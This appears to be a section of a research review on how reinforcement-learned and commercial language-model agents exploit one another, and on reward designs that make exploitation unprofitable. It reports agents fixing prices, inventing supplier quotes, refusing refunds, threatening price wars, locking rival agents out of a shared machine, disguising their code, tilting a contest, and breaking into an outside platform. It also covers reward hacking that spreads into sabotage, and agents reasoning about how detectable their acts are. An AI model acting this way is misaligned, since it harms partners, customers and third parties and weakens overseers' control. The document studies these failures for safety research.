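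The method needs access to the partner's rewards during training, but the finished model does not. If the strength β is too small, agents become greedy as before. If it is too large, they can increase the added term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers also had each agent play half its games against earlier copies of itself, so that it did not adapt only to its latest version.

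### How well it worked

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment in eight runs per game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with one another and with constant cooperators, and against a constant defector they lost only the first round. The average payoffs per round in the other games were:

| Pairing | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
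| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The agents lost little to greedy partners, far less than the cooperators did. When the researchers froze the agents and trained new learners against them with ordinary GRPO, the learners found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate instead. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

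The averages combine runs that ended differently. In each of the splitting games, 2 of the 8 runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

These failed runs may also explain some of the gap in the third row of the table, where the trained agents earned more than the unconditional cooperators they met. If the two failed agents treated cooperators as ordinary greedy agents do, the other six and their partners both earned about 43 in Trust-and-Split, so the apparent exploitation in that game may come entirely from the failed runs. In item splitting, the same correction still leaves the six successful agents with about 131 and the cooperators with about 114. Full cooperation would have earned each side about 128, so the successful agents took some advantage of partners that never retaliate.

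It is unclear whether the failed runs followed the incentives or just broke down. In those runs, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words while playing diverged from those the training software computed. The updates became unreliable, and the models stopped following the required answer format. A test on another model family, Olmo 3 7B, went worse. All three runs in Trust-and-Split collapsed into malformed output after roughly 400 steps, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for that model. The drift to greed appeared in three model families, but the remedy has worked in only one.

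Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. All runs turned greedy in all three games when β was zero, even with the earlier copies as partners. Agents in the item-splitting game fell back to 82.7 points without the earlier copies. In Trust-and-Split, agents never scored above 27 without the comparison between games that share a seed.

### Bargaining with a partner that can refuse

*Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a game in which a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of a product such as a bag of rice. Greed can backfire because both sides get nothing unless they agree. If the seller will take no less than $1 and the buyer will pay no more than $2, they have a surplus of $1 to divide, and a price of $1.50 divides it equally.

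Off-the-shelf models were already evasive in this game. When only one side knew both limits, that side scored between 1.0 and 1.3 across five models, on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Their evasions did not help them, since the buyer still captured 58% to 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B as either the buyer or the seller, with an untrained copy as its partner and its share of the surplus as the reward. They used GRPO and a related method, CISPO. Trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. The trained side's honesty score fell in both roles, by up to 0.72 points for sellers. When sellers were trained with CISPO, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on deals it could have refused.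 Compared with an untrained seller, the trained one meets all three conditions for exploitation, since its gain depends on the buyer's consent.

The gains seem to come more from the offers than from the messages. After joint training, in which one model learned both roles through self-play, the model wrote much the same bland pleasantries as before, but its offers went past the point where the other side should have walked away. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer deals closed, which cut the two sides' total gains by up to 14% of the available surplus.

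Most of the learners in these studies are small, but the effect on bargaining also appears in larger ones. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter negotiator that captured more than twice as much surplus as frontier models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. It also remained effective against stronger partners it had not faced in training.

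Training on reward does not always make a model bargain harder, though. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models that had learned from examples to be selective about deals became biased towards closing them after training on reward. If a failed negotiation earns no reward, a model can earn as much by conceding as by holding out.

A model can also gain at the expense of its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models of 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, then trained each model on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. This method is simpler than a policy gradient because the model only imitates its winning attempts. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons in the paper's main count. Some of the increases are large only in relative terms.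 For example, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Qwen's sales barely improved in that case, so it is unclear whether the extra misrepresentation won customers. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 6.6%, even though its posts became more popular.

### Whether the behaviour spreads

An agent that learns to claim every coin in a game may behave normally everywhere else. Piche and colleagues measured behaviour only within their games. He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of wider effects in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B on games with four to six players and two teams. In Werewolves, for instance, two players belong to a hidden team, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The researchers first trained the model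 to imitate winning play by stronger models, then trained it with GRPO, using a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost.

This training changed how the hidden players deceived others more than how much they deceived them. The share of their speeches that accused somebody they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 40% after 240 training steps, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. Players can use the record of the game to expose a false statement of fact, but they often cannot use it to refute an accusation.

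In this experiment, the deception worked mainly on the opponent the model had trained against. After 180 steps, hidden teams won 74% of games against Gemma 3 27B, up from 52%, but their success against Qwen3.8 27B, which was new to them, stayed at 37.5%. The players who had to find the hidden team learned to coordinate their votes and improved against both opponents.

He and colleagues then tested the model outside the games, on conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news:

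| Response | After imitation | After 240 steps of reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Outright falsehood | 47% | 31% |
| Concealment or equivocation | 27% | 45% |

The model's preference for deception that is hard to refute carried over to an unrelated task, but its share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

Other evidence on spread comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. According to an abstract quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic researchers gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat, and it learned to cheat in real coding environments. The model went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious actors.

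Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute with open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some models and runs showed wider misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misconduct after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. It found no broad change after reward hacking on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

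These findings may not apply to greedy play, because claiming every coin is a legal move in a game whose prompt asks for points, whereas cheating on a coding task goes against what the user wanted. A model could therefore learn to play greedily without learning anything about breaking rules.

Reward training can also change a model's honesty when the task gives it no reason to deceive anyone. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that deliberately rewarding misbehaviour made models slightly worse on other tests of misconduct, but that ordinary training on fixing software bugs also increased lying on one of those tests. To isolate the effect of competing with others, researchers would need to compare the trained model with one given as much reward training on a task without opponents. However, He and colleagues compared their model only with its own earlier stages.

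## Exploitative conduct by language-model agents in markets and shared code

Most of the models in the reward-training experiments were small, and the researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded. Commercial models are much larger, and their developers publish little about the rewards used to train them. Outsiders can test how such models treat one another, but the tests rarely reveal why. A model's weights stay fixed during these tests, so the money an agent makes in a simulated market does not train it. Its conduct comes from its earlier training, its instructions and what happens during the test.

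### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Much of the public evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates with them by e-mail, restocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it also has to pay daily fees and deal with adversarial suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. The system prompt, which the model reads first, instructs it to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

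In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can e-mail one another, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026), so a small price cut can take most of a rival's sales. Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 games, the agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. They could send complaints to a management address, but management never intervened.

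The final balance can serve as the return in the definition of exploitation. Holding the other agents' policies fixed is harder, because language models respond to one another's messages and every game goes differently.

### Cartels, false quotes and broken truces

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, competed in the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and an older Claude. Inc. quotes an e-mail in which the model asked a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, prices it had already arranged with another rival. The model also cited made-up offers to get a lower price from a supplier. Futurism's article *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the model sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. When competitors were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large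 markup.

Sending a rival to an expensive supplier meets all three conditions for exploitation if the baseline is honest advice or silence. The rival's costs rise, and the agent that misled it gains because the rival can no longer match that agent's prices. The chocolate sale, like the sale of water to the hiker in the desert, is exploitative only if the baseline is a fair price.

Later models behaved quite differently. Each round of the Arena had different competitors and only a few games, so the rows of this table are not strictly comparable.

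| Model | Price-fixing with rivals | Other conduct | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | took part | false quotes, no refunds | behind GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | took part in one round, refused in another | no deception found, paid refunds | ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | took part less often | no deception found | behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | started every cartel in five games | false quote, plan to control a rival's supply | behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
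| Claude Opus 5 | took part in all six games | false quotes, pressure on rivals, almost no refunds | behind GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proposed a price floor, then undercut it | paid refunds | ahead of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | none | all three deceived suppliers | GPT-6 Sol won three of four games |

According to Inc. Russia, one truce broke down in July when GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink that cost them $1.50, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the cut the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

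Suppose customers want 90 bottles a day and always buy the cheapest. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a profit of $19.50. If one breaks the agreement and charges $2.14, it sells all 90 and makes $57.60, while the others make nothing. This gain lasts only until the others match the cut, after which each seller makes $19.20.

GPT-5.6 Sol exploited its rivals if the baseline is keeping the agreement, since it gained only because they held their prices. But the rivals were never entitled to $2.15 under competitive pricing, and the breach saved customers a cent. Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke 2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke 1. These counts better reflect how far rivals could trust each model than how much it harmed the market.

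Opus 5 also became a wholesaler. It offered rivals a discount only if they charged retail prices that suited it, and it threatened a price war if they refused. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a similar, earlier plan by Fable 5 to lock a competitor into a "dependent relationship" by controlling the competitor's supply. An agent in this position profits from each sale and can also influence how hard its rival competes.

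No cartels formed in the September round, but the models treated their suppliers badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that suppliers had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A model that has stopped colluding with its competitors may therefore still exploit others.

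### Whether misconduct paid

GPT-5.5 shows that a model can win without cheating. In the Arena, it earned more than Opus 4.7 under the same instruction to maximise money. It cited real competing prices to suppliers, while Opus 4.7 invented some of the prices it cited. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid them all while Opus 4.7 paid none. GPT-5.5's one questionable practice was joining price cartels, but Andon Labs found that it never accepted an invitation to one in the later games against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

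The July games support the same conclusion. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655, about $109 per game, and still won. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so the refunds cost the winner roughly 1.5% of its balance. In one game Opus 5 had reasoned, correctly, that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty, but the saving was small.

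Cartels do not seem to have been essential to high earnings either. The three models in the September round did not collude, and they finished with average balances of $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930. These totalled about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three models in July. The September models may have been better at running the business, so the comparison does not show how much a cartel adds to earnings.

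For the same reason, GPT-5.5's success does not show that Opus 4.7 gained nothing by lying. GPT-5.5 might have been better at choosing stock or setting prices, and an honest Opus 4.7 might have earned even less. To find out, researchers would have to run the same model against the same rivals twice, once as usual and once with its false statements blocked.

### The training that Anthropic removed

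The nearest thing to evidence about causes is a change Anthropic made between two models. According to the *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models. According to Andon Labs, those models had lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, and Opus 4.8 did neither. It still fixed prices, though less often. After one agreement it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%, and it frequently threatened price wars against agents that strayed from the agreed price. Because the price-fixing continued, Anderson overstates the change in *Lessons from Recent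 Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, when he writes that the misconduct disappeared once Anthropic removed the training.

Earnings fell at the same time. The average final balances in the single-player test depended on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before acting:

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
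| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to poorer negotiation and greater susceptibility to scams. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless upgrade to a "membership". Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted.

The missing training probably doesn't explain the whole loss. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory sooner and had to condense its notes more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects this made it lose information. Opus 4.8 earned 73% less than Opus 4.7 at maximum effort but only 27% less at high effort, where this problem was milder. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect of removing the training, although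 it also reflects every other difference between the models.

The same caution applies to the improvement in conduct. Anthropic could examine the training directly, so its conclusion carries more weight than an outsider's guess from the two models' behaviour. But the public evidence is a single before-and-after comparison, and the removed training covered both making money and resisting hostile agents. The first may have encouraged dishonesty, or the second may have taught the model to treat others as enemies. The system card also does not specify whether this training rewarded profit, as training in the controlled bargaining experiments did.

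Resisting lies is a separate skill from telling them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model had to make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the model could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. The model making the decisions had no chance to deceive anyone, so a task like this can measure, and perhaps teach, resistance to lies without rewarding dishonesty.

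Later models did not improve steadily. Fable 5, released soon after Opus 4.8, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. After Andon Labs adjusted for this difference in volume, Fable 5's rate of e-mails about coordinating was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

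Opus 5 then colluded in every Arena game, and Opus 5.5 in none. In May Anthropic was working on new training to restore business skills without the dishonesty. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 received that training, it did not stop them from colluding, and if they did not receive it, something else led them to collude.

More general tests did little to predict this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers misuse, deception of users and many other problems. The model also broke 11 truces and made up quotes in the Arena. The two results are compatible if a model treats users differently from competitors and suppliers, so a good score for its conduct towards one group is weak evidence about its conduct towards the other.

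### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the Arena, the prompt sets the agents against one another. Anthropic also tested agents whose ordinary programming tasks bring them into conflict by accident. A conflict it had seen in real use inspired the test. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. Each copy started without information that the others existed. The test ran for up to four hours, with 120 episodes for each Claude model.

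Every model tested soon concluded that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down rival software, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One copy of Opus 4.8 gave its program a harmless-sounding name so that the others would not find it.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed to a solution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. In the more successful episodes, agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders rather than attacking them. Many then removed their hostile code, apologised in messages left with the program,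 and asked for a human to decide.

Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. A lockout leaves the other agents with almost nothing they can do, so the agent that imposes it clearly gains through their loss of power. If the baseline is stopping to ask the user, a lockout also meets the conditions for exploitation, at least until the agent restores access. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force more quickly.

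In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to end their conflict with a contest that the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to look like it was "metric shopping". It won, and the others gave up their assignments. This was far less destructive than sabotage, but the winner had tilted the contest, and the losers had abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

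### When untrained agents cooperate

Some language-model agents also cooperated in the classic games and the common-pool experiment described earlier, without special training in those tasks. These results rule out a general tendency of language models to exploit whenever they can.

Agents can also work together on larger tasks. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and review one another's findings. Some built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Copies of Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while copies working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 with about a quarter as much computation. Roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside those assigned parts, and within those parts the two methods were about equally efficient. This is evidence that agents can coordinate, but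 because they all had the same goal, it doesn't show whether they would give up something for a rival.

In a harder test, 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building one fantasy game together. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but many conflicted, and few made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the newer Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. No agent gained from the conflicts, so they were not exploitation, though they can look like it if one counts only abandoned work.

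Another experiment shows how agents can ruin a shared resource without exploiting anybody in particular. Several agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 per second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. As with crowding in the apple orchard, each agent would have wanted its own requests to succeed whether or not the others failed.

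Copies of one model can also cooperate too readily or fail at the same time, because they tend to reason alike. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers and a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. A language model already has the concept of a cartel and can propose one, whereas the Q-learning sellers described earlier needed very long training to reach high prices.

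When Anthropic removed the private channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching alone is weaker evidence, because competing sellers of identical goods may also converge on one price. Cooperation among the sellers does not help their customers in either version.

Agents that cooperate with one another can still harm outsiders. Anderson describes how OpenAI agents in a security test in July 2026 used a hidden message board while breaking into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that was not part of the test. Some of the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so.

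### Obedience, pretence, imitation and training

The wording of the vending prompt probably mattered, because an instruction to do whatever it takes can be read as permission to bluff and collude. TechRepublic cites a benchmark on AI managers in which an explicit ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour of every model tested. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 received the same vending instruction and treated suppliers and customers very differently, so the instruction alone cannot account for the difference. In the shared-code test, the agents sabotaged one another even though no prompt told them to win at any cost.

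The models may also behave badly because they know that the market is not real. Fable 5 considered withholding a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs' researchers acknowledged that the models knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench offers individual observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can do so reliably.

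Awareness of the simulation cannot fully explain this conduct either, because it did not remove every restraint. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides which acts to refuse by how easily others could detect them rather than by how much harm they would do. Opus 4.8 gave similar reasons for turning down one chance to collude, saying that it was risky and probably against the rules, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. In another run, Opus 4.8 decided that the rules allowed price coordination and went ahead.

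Imitation of human business could explain many of the tactics the models used. Books and news reports often describe cartels, invented rival offers and price wars, and Fable 5 proposed to call price-fixing "market stabilization", as a human manager might. A model could produce such tactics without ever having been rewarded for them. Imitation explains the differences between models less well. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 presumably both learned from large amounts of similar human writing, yet only Opus 4.7 lied about refunds. Models may learn the tactics from human writing, while later training affects how often they use them.

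The removal of Opus 4.7's business training is the strongest reason to think that training played a part, and it fits the controlled experiments in which rewards for bargaining made models less honest. Anderson argues more generally that different kinds of training with other agents are likely to produce different failures:

- **Competitive training** may reward conflict, attempts to gain influence over others, and exploitation. Anderson's example is the conduct of Claude models in the Arena.
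- **Fully cooperative training** may teach agents to defer to a group. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role in the Hugging Face attack.
- **Training on relative contribution**, in which several agents share a task but the more useful ones earn more reward, may encourage them to claim credit, ride on others' work or hide their methods. Anderson offers this as a prediction and cites no incident.

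According to Anderson, an agent trained to hold firmly to its goal when rivals try to exploit it may also be harder for people to redirect.

The commercial models often discuss the harm in writing, so this evidence does not establish that they have exploitative habits like those the shoving forager learned. In one run, Fable 5 rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal but later proposed it anyway, noting that it could plausibly deny the purpose. Andon Labs interprets such passages as rationalisation of conduct that training had rewarded. But Andon Labs tested the finished model and did not see its training, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its choice.

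## Making exploitation stop paying

Anthropic seems to have made one model more honest by leaving out part of its business training. But the model also earned less, and developers will not always find a part they can remove. Another approach is to change the incentives so that a learner that still maximises its reward gains nothing by exploiting others. Designers can change the learner's own reward, how other agents respond to the learner, the payments between agents, or the rules of the environment.

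### Giving weight to the other agent's return

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an independent learner defects because its update contains its own loss of 1 per unit of cooperation but not its partner's gain of 3. A designer can include that gain by rewarding the agent with V₁ + wV₂, where w is the weight on the partner's return. The slope becomes

−1 + 3w

and the agent learns to cooperate only if w exceeds one third. At w = 0.2 the slope is −0.4, so the agent still ends up always defecting and merely takes longer to get there. Reciprocity had the same threshold.

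In other games, w must exceed the agent's gain divided by the other agent's loss. An agent that takes the other's coin in the Coin Game gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the threshold is one half. In the earlier foraging example, the attacker gained two apples and its rival lost two, so the threshold is 1, and the attacker would have to value its rival's apples more than its own. A moderate weight therefore deters exploitation when the victim loses much more than the exploiter gains, but not when value only moves from one agent to the other.

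Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) call such weights "caring coefficients" in *Be Considerate*. The designer supplies a set of possible value functions for the other agents, with a probability for each, so the agent does not need to know what the others want.

Giving one agent's return too much weight can be wasteful and can harm others, as an example in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows. An AI agent, Alice and Bob each have to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. Alice also loses 20 points if someone walks through her garden. The AI agent gives Bob's return the same weight as its own. If it gives Alice's return no weight, it cuts through the garden, and at a weight of 1 it walks around. At a weight of 10 it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the long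 way too. The fence saves Alice the 20 points she would lose if Bob crossed her garden, so the AI agent gains from building it only at weights above about 2.5. The fence lowers the three agents' total return by at least 30 points.

Alamdari and colleagues also propose a penalty that discourages harm without rewarding help. When the agent finishes its task, its reward includes the return the others can now expect or the return they could expect at the start, whichever is lower. Suppose a rival could expect three apples at the start. Leaving it with one lowers the agent's reward by twice the caring coefficient, but leaving it with five gives the agent no more reward than leaving it with three.

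This penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, so an agent is not penalised for keeping a bystander shut in behind a box that was already there. An agent that expects a penalty when it finishes may also put off finishing, although Alamdari and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen if every step has a negative reward and the agent does not discount future rewards. A bigger limitation is that the other agents in their model follow fixed policies, so we cannot tell from it whether a selfish learner would take advantage of a considerate agent.

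### Aversion to unequal rewards

A designer can also make an agent's concern for others depend on who is ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed for people. With N agents, agent i's reward becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

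The α term lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead of it, and the β term lowers it when the agent is ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues compare the two terms to envy and guilt, but the method doesn't require the agent to have feelings.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator now earns 4 − 4β, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation if β is above one quarter. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because an agent that is ahead weights its own points by 1 − β and the other's by β, and at β = ¼ the second weight is one third of the first. Above this threshold, the guilt term removes greed and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Fear remains, because cooperating with a defector earns −4α and mutual defection still earns 1.

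Rewards in a foraging game arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues had each agent compare running totals that gave older rewards gradually less weight. They trained groups of five in Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, and in Harvest, a version of Perolat and colleagues' harvesting game. Agents in both games could fine one another, which took 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's.

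Guilt worked well in Cleanup. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose. Guilt helped only a little in Harvest, because an agent's lead depended heavily on which apples happened to be nearby. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but it worked in Harvest even if only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined those that picked too much, and the others learned to pick less.

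When the researchers delayed these signals, their benefit disappeared. A learner has trouble connecting overharvesting with the harm it does to the group much later, whereas a gap in rewards appears at once.

Both terms have serious drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required most of the group to have the guilt term. The envious agent preserved the orchard, but fines consumed much of what the group gained. Envy can also produce spite. In a separate test with two rooms, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though doing so gained them no apples.

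### Cooperation that depends on the partner

An agent that values its partner's return whatever the partner does is easy to exploit. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich measured this by training pure cooperators on the sum of both players' rewards, which corresponds to w = 1. They then used the same cooperative policy to build a reciprocating agent:

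1. Before meeting any partner, the agent learns a cooperative policy from the summed rewards and a selfish policy from its own reward, both in self-play.
2. It begins by cooperating. After each move by the partner, it simulates how much more the partner stands to gain than it would have from the cooperative move, and adds the difference to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the agent follows its selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
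4. It then goes back to cooperating.

Compared with mutual cooperation, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough to outweigh the gain.

Lerer and Peysakhovich gave each strategy three scores. Self-match is what an agent earns with its own copy. Safety is what it earns against a selfish agent, minus what a selfish agent would earn there. Incentive is how much better a partner does by cooperating with it than by being selfish. The scores in the Coin Game were:

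| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Reciprocating | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Unforgiving | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The unforgiving agent turned selfish for good as soon as its partner made any move other than the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two such agents soon stopped cooperating, because many moves in the Coin Game are equally harmless. The reciprocating agent avoided this problem by judging moves on how they affected the partner's return. It also did well in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earned 1 point and took 2 from the opponent. Its safety score there was −1, compared with −18 for the pure cooperator.

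A reciprocating agent still loses some reward to a persistent defector, because it offers to cooperate again after every punishment. Raising the threshold for punishment stops the agent from punishing defections that never happened, but lets more real defections go unpunished. The method also requires a simulator of the game and knowledge of the partner's rewards, and it assumes there is one obvious way to share the benefits of cooperation.

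*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that doesn't require an agent to know its partner's rewards. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, estimates what it would earn if the two swapped places, and adds that estimate, times a weight α, to the value of the action. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner it expects to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 4 + 0α, so the agent cooperates when α exceeds one third, the same threshold as for w.

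Used alone, this leaves the agent open to exploitation. Against a selfish PPO learner in the repeated game, the agent earned 0.7 points per round while the learner earned 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore also train a hostile policy, which is spiteful because it subtracts the swapped estimate instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When this total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps.

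The table gives the two players' combined reward per round. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO and a pre-trained switching agent | PPO and a switching agent that learns during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
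| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The swapped estimate can work even when the players have different payoffs. In a further test, one player of the Prisoner's Dilemma received 9, 7, −2 and −4 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and pairs of agents with the cooperative policy still reached the best joint outcome.

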